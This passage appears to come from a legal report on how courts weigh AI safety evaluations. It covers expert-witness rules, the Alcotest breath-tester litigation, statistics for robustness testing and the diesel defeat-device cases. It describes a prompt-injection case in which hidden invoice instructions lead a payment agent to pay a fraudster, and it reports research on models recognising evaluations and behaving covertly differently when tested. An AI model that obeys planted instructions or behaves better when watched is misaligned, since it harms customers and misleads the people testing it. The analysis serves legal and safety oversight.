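But Fujitsu's records were so full partly because subpostmasters could see that their accounts were wrong and rang the helpline. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a ranking system usually sees only the rejection. An AI developer's records could therefore be nearly empty even if its system makes many mistakes, so a court would also need experiments.

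For the same reason, courts in AI cases cannot follow everything Fraser wrote about statistics. He said he would have refused permission for a statistician because detailed technical analysis of the incidents was more helpful. For a trained model, though, a test on thousands of examples is often the best evidence available. His objections to Worden's assumptions still apply. Worden treated the claimants as typical subpostmasters, and the developer of the ranking system treated applications with hardly any career gaps as typical. In both cases, even a flawless calculation could provide little evidence about the people who were harmed.

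AI experts may be able to repeat the decision in dispute, which nobody could do with the Oklahoma crash that Barr and Koopman studied. If the developer saved the original application and an exact copy of the model version that processed it, an expert could run the application again hundreds of times, with and without the career gap, and measure the difference. But if the developer deleted that version after an update, the experts would be arguing about what the system might have done, as the experts did over the Camry.

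The approach in *Martlet* would suit AI well if good guidance existed. A large-scale fire test shows how a whole wall behaves without anyone having to explain what happens inside it, and evaluators can test a model in the same way. A pass would prove less for a model that faces deliberate attack, though, because attackers, unlike a fire, can look for weak points and keep changing their methods until one works.

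## How do expert witnesses turn test results into evidence?

Someone has to explain to a court what a fire test's result proves and whether the test was sound. In an AI case, an expert witness will usually do this for a safety evaluation, which is a test or set of tests meant to show how the system behaves. In the United States, the judge examines the expert's methods before a jury hears the opinion and can exclude that opinion, so a company can lose its best evidence before the trial begins.

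### Getting past the judge

For decades American courts asked mainly whether other specialists accepted the expert's method. That test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), and a few states still use it, according to *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025). In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a longer list of questions: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it gives a wrong answer, whether technical standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. A judge may give some of these more weight than others and may accept a method that does badly on one.

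*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to check that expert testimony is reliable, so that it also covers engineers and others who rely on skill or experience. The expert in that case had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his opinion. Some AI evaluators work in a similar way, talking to a model until it misbehaves. They may be very good at it, but in court they would have to explain how their experience leads to their conclusion.

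Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge must check that expert testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Since 2023, the rule has also stated that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe. A judge who doubts that a set of test questions reflects real use must now resolve that doubt before letting the jury hear the expert.

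### A chatbot test under *Daubert*

Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals customers' account details, and the bank sues the developer. The developer's expert sends the chatbot 2,000 messages designed to extract such details. Another AI model grades the replies and flags 95 as leaks. After correcting for the grader's mistakes, the expert wants to tell the jury that the chatbot leaks about 2% of the time.

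She can easily show that her method is testable, because anyone with the same chatbot and messages can repeat her work. It is harder to show that the messages resemble what real attackers send. If the developer trained the chatbot on similar messages, it may resist them but fail against slightly different ones. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual. And if the real leak happened when a customer uploaded a document, but the expert tested only typed messages, her 2% figure could be useless to the jury even if it is correct for the test, which is a reason to exclude it under *Daubert*.

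Under *Daubert*, courts consider how often the expert's method gets things wrong, which is different from the chatbot's 2% failure rate. Her method depends on the grading model. Suppose the model catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies. Then about 36 of the 95 flagged replies are real leaks, and the other 59 are false alarms.

If the grader flags a share *o* of all replies, catches a share *c* of real leaks and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies, the true leak rate is (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). With these numbers, the rate is 2%. But the result depends heavily on *f*, which the expert has to measure separately.

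| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Estimated leak rate | Estimated leaks in 2,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 63 |
| 3% | 2.0% | 40 |
| 4% | 0.9% | 17 |

If she never compared the grader with human readers, she has no good reason to pick one row over another, and the bank's lawyer will point this out. She could fix the problem here with little work by having a few people read the 95 flagged replies and a random sample of the rest. Checking the grading would take far more work for an AI agent whose test runs each produce hundreds of pages of records.

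A published technical standard for this kind of test would help an expert witness show that she did not design the test to suit her client. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed American court decisions in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* and expect AI standards to be used in injury cases mainly as evidence, including as "anchors for expert testimony". An expert who followed one would still have to defend it because, as they also point out, these standards are appearing unusually early, before engineers have settled on norms or learned much from accidents.

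Whether specialists accept her method depends on what she says it can show. Almost all of them accept that attacking a model is a good way to find its weaknesses, but far fewer would accept that one team's 2,000 messages can show how often a bank's customers are at risk. A judge might therefore let her tell the jury what the chatbot did in her test, but not let her call the chatbot safe.

### When nobody can explain the tool

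Judges have rejected the work of experts who relied on AI tools they did not understand. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used a program that scored the importance of patents. In March 2025 the judge excluded his testimony, partly because he could not explain how the program calculated the scores. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The court entered the same question into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. Dyer and colleagues, who describe both cases, advise experts to record every tool, prompt and output.

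Specialists in AI have also made mistakes when using it. In January 2025 a federal court in Minnesota excluded an expert's whole declaration because he had drafted it with GPT-4o and it cited two academic works that did not exist. Four months later, in a case against Anthropic, a judge struck out one paragraph of the company's expert evidence because Claude had got a citation wrong. The cited article was real, which probably explains the milder penalty.

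The bank case's expert cannot fully explain how her grading model reaches its verdicts either, but she can measure how often it is wrong. The Advisory Committee considered this situation when it drafted proposed Rule 707 for AI evidence. A party might avoid Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, by having an employee with no special knowledge present an AI system's output. Under Rule 707, that output would have to meet the same requirements as an expert's opinion. Rule 707 could apply to a safety evaluation if the developer offered the grader's results through the technician who ran it. If an expert presented the evaluation, Rule 702 would apply.

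The draft's explanatory note recommends that judges exclude most AI output that nobody can explain, but a party could overcome the lack of explanation if an expert described how the system was trained and validation studies showed a low error rate. The note also suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. The same questions are sensible for a safety evaluation under the existing rules.

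The rule may never take effect. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). More than 70 written comments followed, according to the law firm Baker Botts. One critic testified that a search for cases in which someone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert had found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others worried that the rule would encourage people to offer AI evidence without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

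In May 2026 the committee revised the proposed rule so that a party would ordinarily need an expert after all, but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

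### A breath tester on trial

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide how far good test results can make up for not knowing how a machine works. Twenty drivers in Middlesex County had challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. Under New Jersey law, driving with at least 0.08% alcohol in the blood is an offence in itself, so the machine's reading could be enough to convict. The opinion describes the work needed to determine whether that reading was reliable.

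The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence and report his findings to the justices. Draeger refused to disclose its source code and declined his invitation to join the case. King concluded that he could hold this refusal against the machine. He went ahead with evidence from black-box testing, in which technicians give the machine samples with a known alcohol content and check its readings. After four months of testimony, he reported in February 2007 that the Alcotest was reliable, provided the State made certain changes.

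The justices saw the logic of black-box testing, which is that how a machine works may matter little if it keeps reading known samples correctly. But the drivers had constitutional rights at stake, and once Draeger changed its mind and joined the case, the court ordered that an independent software firm review the code. The two sides could not agree on a firm, and King did not feel equipped to choose one, so the court let each side hire its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and King heard another ten days of testimony as a result.

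The review uncovered one error that could produce a wrong result. The Alcotest measured each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell. If the readings from the first two breaths were too far apart, the driver gave a third, which made six readings. The list the program used to calculate the result had room for only four, and one fuel-cell reading was altered. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead, to the driver's disadvantage. Draeger's expert found the error, and Brian Shaffer, the company's programmer, admitted responsibility. All six readings still appeared correctly on the printout, so the court ordered the State to recalculate the result in every pending case with a third breath.

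Shaffer also revealed a feature that both software firms had missed. Ageing fuel cells give readings that are too low, so the program could raise a fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The justices accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound, although it undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were independent. They also excused what the code review had missed, reasoning that a fundamental fault in the code would have shown up in the black-box tests. The defendants had fought for the review because they distrusted those tests.

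The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors and complained that the code followed no recognisable design criteria. The New Jersey court rejected this argument because nobody had shown that the flaws could change a reading. It called them stylistic or theoretical and declined to require any programming standard. A similar argument may have helped persuade the Oklahoma jury in the Toyota case five years later.

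The court was stricter about how far a driver's readings could differ from each other. The software allowed twice the range that the justices considered scientifically appropriate. They required every reading to be within 0.005 percentage points or 5% of the average, whichever was wider. In one of their examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, all at or above the legal limit of 0.08. The average is 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls outside that range, so the State may not use the result to prove that the driver was over the limit.

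The justices also lowered the minimum breath sample for women over 60 from 1.5 litres to 1.2, because data from Alabama and Germany showed that many of them could not produce 1.5 litres. Otherwise, police could have charged a woman with refusing the test when she could not blow enough air.

From then on, the State had to recalibrate each machine every six months instead of once a year, and print the software version on every report. It also had to restore a feature, disabled in New Jersey's version, that shut the machine down after a catastrophic software error. Only Draeger could alter the software, and the State had to give the public specific notice of each change. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers training at a reasonable cost. Because nobody can cross-examine a machine, the State had to hand over twelve documents about the machine's condition in each prosecution and make the operator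 available for questioning.

The conditions proved hard to enforce. In 2013 a group of defendants complained that the State had not revised the software or created a searchable database of results, both of which the court had ordered. *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (Claims Journal, 2013) reports that the court ruled the test still reliable and the database good enough. Five years later, in *State v. Cassidy*, the New Jersey Supreme Court found that calibrating a machine without a properly certified thermometer made its results unreliable. One man's failure to calibrate machines correctly opened more than 20,000 convictions to review. The New Jersey State Bar Association (2023) reports that about a fifth of the letters to affected drivers were undeliverable and that as many as 7,000 people may have been left off the mailing list. A sound evaluation of an AI model can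 likewise lose its value if the company that deploys the model skips the maintenance the evaluators assumed.

### The same exercise for a language model

An expert examining the bank's chatbot would first need the exact version in dispute. The New Jersey Supreme Court's 2007 order in *State v. Chun* limited the code review to software versions 3.8 and 3.11, to the extent that the police had used them in the pending cases. A chatbot's product name would not identify the version that precisely. The expert would also need the system instructions, which the bank or the developer wrote and customers do not see. She would need the documents and tools the chatbot could use, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, and any separate filter that screened its replies. A change to any one of these could create the leak or remove it.

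Logs of the original conversations record what the chatbot did. Developers may delete these logs after a few weeks, sometimes for good privacy reasons, and they also retire old models. American law generally requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but the developer may not realise that this includes last spring's model. The bank's lawyers should therefore use their first letter to list everything they want preserved, and ask the court for an order if the developer refuses.

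The expert then has to run each test many times. If the chatbot leaks in 1% of attempts with a particular message, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will show no leak. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. In *Weber*, the changing answers counted against the expert because he had kept no record of what he asked. An expert who reports the full spread of answers from hundreds of runs can present the variation as a finding.

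She can also test the chatbot with material whose contents she already knows, as was done with the Alcotest breath tester. Before each driver's test, the Alcotest measured a solution with a known alcohol content of 0.10% and had to give a reading between 0.095 and 0.105. The expert could plant invented account details in the chatbot's files and count how often they appear in its replies. A simple text search would find exact copies, leaving less for the grading model to judge. This works for leaks because everyone can agree on what one looks like, but it would not work for a claim that a chatbot gave reckless medical advice, since doctors might disagree about the correct answer.

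Source code would be much less useful than it was in *Chun*. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, matter more. The developer will be very reluctant to hand those over, since anyone with a copy could run the model. But an expert seldom needs a copy, because she could test a preserved version on the developer's own computers, under a court order protecting its secrets. If the developer refused that, the court could draw the conclusion that King considered drawing about Draeger. The claimant should also ask to question the engineers. Two software firms read the Alcotest's code without noticing the fuel-cell adjustment, and the court learned of it only because Shaffer testified.

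### Who chooses and pays the experts

American courts mostly rely on experts whom the parties choose and pay. Federal judges can appoint their own but rarely do. Relying on the parties' experts favours whoever has more money, and in New Jersey it eventually stopped a case. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court agreed to examine the Alcotest 9510, the successor to the machine in *Chun*, through the prosecution of a driver, Colleen Cunningham. She argued that she should not have to pay for experts on a question affecting drivers across the state. The State replied that paying for them would create a conflict of interest, because it would have a say in which experts its opponent hired.

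The court refused to make the State pay for the driver's experts, and she withdrew her challenge. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025) ended the case after almost three years without a ruling on the machine. Other drivers can still challenge it, one at a time and at their own expense. A rejected job applicant who wanted an expert to test a ranking system would also have to pay for the work alone, unless a regulator, a campaign group or many other applicants shared the cost.

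English judges have more control over experts. A party needs the court's permission to use one, and the expert's main duty is to the court, whoever pays them. The judge can appoint a single expert for both sides, or order the two experts to meet and write down where they agree and disagree, as the Horizon experts did. In the bank's case, the experts might record in a joint statement that they both accept the 2,000 messages as a fair test and disagree only about the grader's false alarms. The judge could then ask for a few hundred replies to be read by hand, which might settle most of the dispute.

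Australian courts helped to popularise concurrent evidence, which English judges also use. The experts give evidence together and can question each other, while the judge leads the discussion. Although a confident expert may still persuade the judge more than a careful one, this format suits AI disputes fairly well because another specialist will notice a weak answer about grading models faster than most lawyers would.

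In Germany and France, the judge usually appoints the expert, and the parties comment on the report or hire their own specialists to criticise it. The appointed expert has less reason to favour one side. But the judge has to know whom to appoint, and King did not feel able to choose a software firm even after four months of evidence about the Alcotest. The choice could be harder in AI, since many of the leading experts on the most capable models work for the developers.

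The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a group of EU countries, has technically qualified judges who sit alongside legally qualified ones. A judge with a background in machine learning would need less help to see why the grader's false alarms matter. But the parties cannot cross-examine a judge whose knowledge is out of date. The court cannot hear AI safety disputes, so a country that wanted technical judges for them would have to arrange this separately.

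### How well judges follow the evidence

*Daubert* only works if judges understand the answers to its questions. A 2001 survey of 400 American state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found that most supported the judge's role in screening experts, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof by testing. Only 4% clearly understood error rates. The survey is 25 years old, and today's judges may do better. But a judge in the bank's case would need to understand error rates, because the chatbot's failure rate and the grader's error rate are both percentages and are easy to confuse.

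Federal judges seem to have had little practice with disputes over AI evidence so far. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites a survey in which only fifteen judges reported having dealt with deepfakes, fake recordings or images made with AI. That is an indirect measure, because a dispute over whether a video is genuine is quite different from one over a safety evaluation. In May 2026 the committee was studying the results of an AI survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026).

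Judges can get some help from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for the American courts that now has a chapter on AI. But they can't determine from general guidance whether a particular grader was accurate enough, so much depends on how clearly the experts explain their work. The justices in *Chun* followed a fairly technical programming error because Shaffer had explained it candidly and the correction was arithmetic that they could put on a worksheet for the lower courts. The expert in the bank's case could do the same with her formula, showing the judge how much the leak rate changes when the grader's false-alarm rate goes from 3% to 4%.

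## How would a court decide whether robustness testing was adequate?

A judge who understands how error rates are calculated still has to decide whether the developer tested the right things, and enough of them. This problem will be common in disputes about robustness, because a system that performs well under one kind of difficulty can fail badly under another.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads invoices and pays them, and the contract promises "adequate robustness testing". Before release, the company tested the agent on 300 difficult invoices, and it paid the right account every time. Six months later, a fraudster sends a customer an invoice that hides instructions to the agent in the small print. The agent follows them and pays $2 million into the fraudster's account.

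### What engineers can measure

The company could have tested the agent under noise, such as coffee stains and crooked scans. It could have changed the conditions, for example by using invoices from a country with different layouts and taxes. It could also have paid people to attack the agent with forged invoices. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance to noise and changed conditions "natural robustness" and resistance to deliberate attack "adversarial robustness".

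Engineers usually measure natural robustness by how far performance drops. If the agent pays 99.5% of clean invoices correctly and 97% of stained ones, its accuracy has dropped by 2.5 percentage points. For attacks, they often report the share that succeed. Neither measure can be converted into the other, and a change that improves one aspect of performance can worsen another. Tamponi and colleagues cite batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

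They also want developers to specify which aspects of performance must stay stable. The agent could stop every fraudster by refusing any invoice that looked slightly odd, but many honest suppliers would then go unpaid. An expert who calls the agent "robust" should therefore be ready to say what stayed stable and under which disturbances.

Even similar systems can need quite different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of AI that looks for disease in medical images. Researchers working on kidney cancer tested their system against six kinds of deliberate attack. Researchers working on tuberculosis trained theirs on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and then tested it on American ones. Both groups were testing robustness, but neither test could replace the other.

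Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but names none of these tests. The international standards on neural networks, the type of AI behind most current systems, help only a little. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted as a European document, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. It sorts the methods into statistical ones, which measure the drop in performance; formal ones, which use mathematical proof; and empirical ones, which rely on experiment and expert judgement. Part 2 covers the formal methods. A proof might show that no small change in a scan's brightness can make the agent misread a digit, but it would not cover an invoice with hidden instructions. Part 3, on attacks and changed conditions, was still in preparation in 2025.

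American guidance is no more specific. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, and Buscemi and colleagues describe its guidance as high-level. Their own checklist includes things a court could look for, such as stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and faults that engineers introduce on purpose to see whether the system recovers. It does not specify how much of each is required.

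Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, with more detailed standards for each field. Each field would have a list of the disturbances that matter there and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests, to which developers could add new methods and lessons. A list for payment software would help in the invoice case, because the judge could check whether it included hidden instructions. If someone kept dated copies, the updates would also create a record of what the industry knew and when. But the proposal deals more with choosing tests than with setting pass marks, so a developer could run every recommended test and still face a dispute about whether the results were good enough.

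### What 300 clean results prove

An agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a failure, and an agent that failed more often would have an even smaller chance. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 tests with no failures. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

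The agent handles a million invoices a day across all its customers, and the customer's expert would tell the judge that a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 wrong payments a day. She would add that if the true failure rate had been 0.5%, the agent would still have had a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests.

The company's expert would reply that 10,000 wrong payments a day is an upper bound, not an estimate, and that the test is also consistent with ten or none. The company also picked difficult invoices for the test, so the agent should do better on ordinary ones. If the agent has since paid 180 million invoices and customers have reported only 40 wrong payments, the real failure rate is probably far below 1%.

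Both experts' mathematics is correct, but the judge has to decide whether the testing was adequate. Because the contract promised adequate testing, the customer does not have to prove that the agent fails 1% of the time, only that the test was too small to detect a failure rate that any buyer would reject. The 40 complaints in six months are good evidence about the agent, but the company did not have them when it decided that 300 tests were enough.

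The calculation also assumes that the tests were independent. If the company took 30 invoice layouts and changed the names and amounts ten times in each, it may have only about 30 independent results, because an agent that reads a layout correctly once will probably read it correctly again. The upper bound would then be close to 10%.

The choice of invoices matters even more, because the bound applies only to invoices like those in the test. If none of the 300 contained hidden instructions, the result puts no bound on how often such instructions work, and testing three million more invoices of the same kind would not change that.

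### What 200 attempts can do

Suppose the company did test for hidden instructions and found that they worked in 0.5% of attempts. Even at that low rate, a fraudster who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

The company's expert would dispute the assumption that the attempts are independent. An agent that resists a trick once may resist it every time. In the extreme case, one trick in 200 always works and the others never do, so a fraudster who sends the same trick 200 times has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding. The company may also block senders who look suspicious. If it blocks each one after five attempts, each sender's chance falls to about 2.5%, even if the attempts are independent.

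The customer's expert would answer that fraudsters change their approach when it fails, open new accounts when blocked, and tell each other what worked. The 63% figure could be too low for attackers who learn.

The experts could settle part of this with an experiment. They could let a team attack a preserved copy of the agent for a week, with the company's blocking rules switched on, and record how many attempts it took to get a payment through. They would still have to agree on how skilled the team should be.

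### What the judge would have to settle

The judge would start by identifying the conditions the agent had to handle. The contract and sales material may settle this, for example if the company advertised the agent for "invoices from any supplier". That clearly covers an honest supplier's stained invoice. The company might argue that it doesn't cover a forged one, because a fraudster isn't a supplier, but a judge would probably be unpersuaded, since software that pays invoices is bound to receive forged ones.

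The court would next have to decide how capable an attacker the company had to prepare for. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. An agent with access to bank accounts is more like the car. Even so, few judges would expect the maker of invoice software to defend it against a foreign intelligence service, so the experts would need to explain how much skill and money the fraud took.

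As with the melanoma app, the judge would also have to weigh how bad each kind of failure is. If a thousand payments a day are each 50 cents too high, customers lose $500 a day, and most of them could get the money back. One stolen payment of $2 million every 100 days is far rarer, but costs an average of $20,000 a day.

Finally, the judge would want to know what more testing would have cost. The table assumes $5 for each test.

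| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $150,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $15 million |

A company that handles a million invoices a day would struggle to explain why it did not spend another $13,500 to reach the second row. The last row is harder to demand, and the company might have a new version to test by the time it finished. But the customer's best argument does not depend on any of these rows, because testing fifty invoices with hidden instructions would have cost $250.

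To weigh that argument without hindsight bias, the judge would need dated evidence that developers knew about such attacks when the company released the agent. Security warnings, research papers and earlier complaints could all provide it.

### Cars that recognised the test

Some tests misrepresent real use because of how they are designed, as Dyson argued about testing vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a different problem because they could detect when they were being tested.

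New car models in the EU had to pass a laboratory test that followed a fixed pattern of urban and faster driving. French prosecutors investigated some of these cars, and a technical expert found software that detected the phases of the test. During the test, the software made fuller use of a system that reduces nitrogen oxide emissions by sending exhaust gas back into the engine. On the road, it partly switched the system off. The expert concluded that the cars would have polluted much less if the system had worked on the road as it did in the laboratory, but would have needed more frequent and expensive maintenance.

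The French judge asked the EU's top court what counts as a "defeat device", which EU law prohibits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Un constructeur ne peut installer un dispositif d’invalidation qui améliore systématiquement* (2020) refers to the manufacturer only as "X", but BNN Bloomberg (2020) identifies it as Volkswagen. The judges held that software is a defeat device if it detects the approval test in order to improve the car's results and get it approved. A later order on identical questions, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Court (Seventh Chamber) of 6 May 2021* (2021), repeats that this applies even if the improvement also appears "occasionally, under normal conditions of vehicle use". The law allows an exception to protect the engine, but the judges limited it to immediate risks that make the car dangerous to drive, so keeping the engine clean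 does not qualify.

The English courts have since considered much less obvious devices. About 1.6 million people sued many carmakers, and Cockerill (2026) decided the main legal questions in July in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*. The claimants alleged roughly 40 defeat devices in a sample of cars. They described only about seven as recognising the test, and did not say that any was the same as Volkswagen's. They mostly argued that the pollution controls worked well in the test and less well outside it.

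Cockerill held that this was not enough. In her reading, a defeat device has to sense the test, or conditions close to it, and "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the controls work better there. Without that requirement, she thought, a manufacturer could break the law with a tiny adjustment at −10°C. She included conditions close to the test because manufacturers could otherwise evade the ban by choosing slightly wider ones. The signs she gave of such a "boundary device" are settings close to the limits of the test and no good reason for choosing them.

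One Mercedes device, which controlled the engine's coolant temperature, fitted that description. At test temperatures, its timer lasted slightly longer than the test, and Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this. Cockerill also ruled against a fuel-injection mode in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. The mode had run for only one second in a road test. She accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but it was set up to give its greatest benefit in the official test. Brick Court Chambers (2026) counts one unlawful device out of ten for Mercedes, one out of six for Peugeot-Citroën and none for Ford, Renault or Nissan.

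The result depends heavily on the judge's definition of a defeat device. According to Constable (2026), the claimants in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* calculate that 12 of the 20 sample cars would have had defeat devices under her alternative findings. They planned to seek permission to appeal. Legal Futures' *Appeal in offing after Dieselgate ruling goes largely for car makers* quotes their lawyers as saying that Britain now allows devices that would probably be illegal across the EU.

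The most useful part of the judgment for AI may be its account of how hard it was to prove that a device made the emissions controls less effective. The experts restored old software and drove the cars in laboratories and on roads, and their reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. Cockerill still found no fully satisfactory way to isolate the effect of one setting. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), adds that analysis on paper will usually be insufficient without test data.

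Cockerill was more comfortable deciding which conditions counted as normal. The claimants wanted the controls to work from −15°C to 40°C. She would have chosen 3°C to 30°C, and altitudes up to 600 metres, because drivers regularly meet those conditions. A judge could similarly decide which invoices an agent has to handle.

### Preparing for the test

Ford compared tuning a car for the test to applying for a job, where nobody objects if applicants present their strengths. Cockerill agreed that a manufacturer isn't cheating if it already knows its car would pass without the tuning and only wants a better result. She was less forgiving of a manufacturer that tuned its car in order to pass and learned only later that it would have passed anyway.

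AI developers tune their systems for tests too. If the invoice company trained and tested its agent on the same forged invoices, the agent might resist only those. It would behave the same way in the test and in use, so it would contain nothing like a defeat device, but its test score would be almost no evidence that it could resist other forgeries. A judge could find the testing inadequate without deciding whether anyone cheated.

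Cockerill also allowed some cars to empty a filter before the test, because otherwise nobody would know how full it was and the results would vary. AI testers do something similar when they clear an agent's memory before every run. This makes results easier to compare, but it could hide a problem if customers' agents keep their memories for months.

### Models that recognise evaluations

AI models can often tell a safety evaluation from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which leading models sorted transcripts into evaluations and real use better than chance, though the best did worse than a simple human baseline. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the detector could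 pick the evaluation prompt from a pair of one evaluation prompt and one ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time.

Models do not always say when they recognise a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An expert who searched the transcripts for such remarks would miss most of the cases in which the model recognised a test.

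A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a court only if it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on this. The model behaved covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. The effect was statistically clear but partial, and the speaker did not know exactly why.

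Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A developer could therefore cite evaluation awareness in its own defence, arguing that its model behaved badly in a regulator's test because it knew no one would be harmed.

The Volkswagen case is only partly comparable, because somebody wrote the software that detected the emissions test, and the French expert could show what it did. During training, a model can learn to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it, and there may be no single piece of code for an expert to find. Under Cockerill's definition, the claimant would have to show that the system objectively operates with the purpose of doing better in the test. The Peugeot-Citroën finding shows that a judge can infer such a purpose from how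 a device works, but that inference would still be strained for a model that nobody designed to behave that way.

The EU's newer law on car emissions, which Cockerill quotes, might fit AI better. It bans any "manipulation device" that makes a vehicle appear compliant in tests when it does not comply on the road. The definition does not mention sensing or purpose, but she read it as still aimed at cheating, as the older law was.

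Even without any cheating, the customer could argue that testing was inadequate because the developer relied on results it had reason to doubt. The main evidence would then be what the developer knew about evaluation awareness and what it did about it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misbehaviour in an early version of Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this from Anthropic's report on the model. A developer that publishes such a warning is in a much better position than one that reports only the favourable result.

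A developer can also check whether its tests look artificial to the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam says it is being tested in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which measures resistance to attempts to get past the model's safeguards and is therefore directly relevant to a dispute about deliberate attacks. Similar rates also do not prove that the model mistook the tests for real use because, as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without saying so.

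### From easy cases to hard ones

A court could easily decide the invoice case if the company had done no robustness testing. The judge would need the company's records and perhaps an engineer to confirm that such testing was ordinary practice, but nobody would have to calculate an upper bound.

The case would be almost as easy if the company had found the problem and ignored it. If an employee had written before release that "it follows instructions in the footer", and a manager had replied that customers would never notice, it would hardly matter whether 300 tests were enough. The company could still argue that the warning was vague or that a fix would have made the agent useless, but judges decide such disputes all the time. The Horizon records were damaging because they also showed that people had known about problems and not acted on them.

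A case is also fairly simple if the company tested a different version from the one it sold, or didn't test under conditions that its own advertising mentioned. A case about software designed to recognise a test can be easy too, if experts can find the instruction that does it. If they can't, the parties may need something like the diesel trial.

Disputes over the number of tests are harder to decide. A statistician can show what 300 or 3,000 tests would have detected, but the judge has to weigh the possible losses against the cost of more testing. The extreme cases will be clear, but two careful judges could disagree about a wide range of cases in between.

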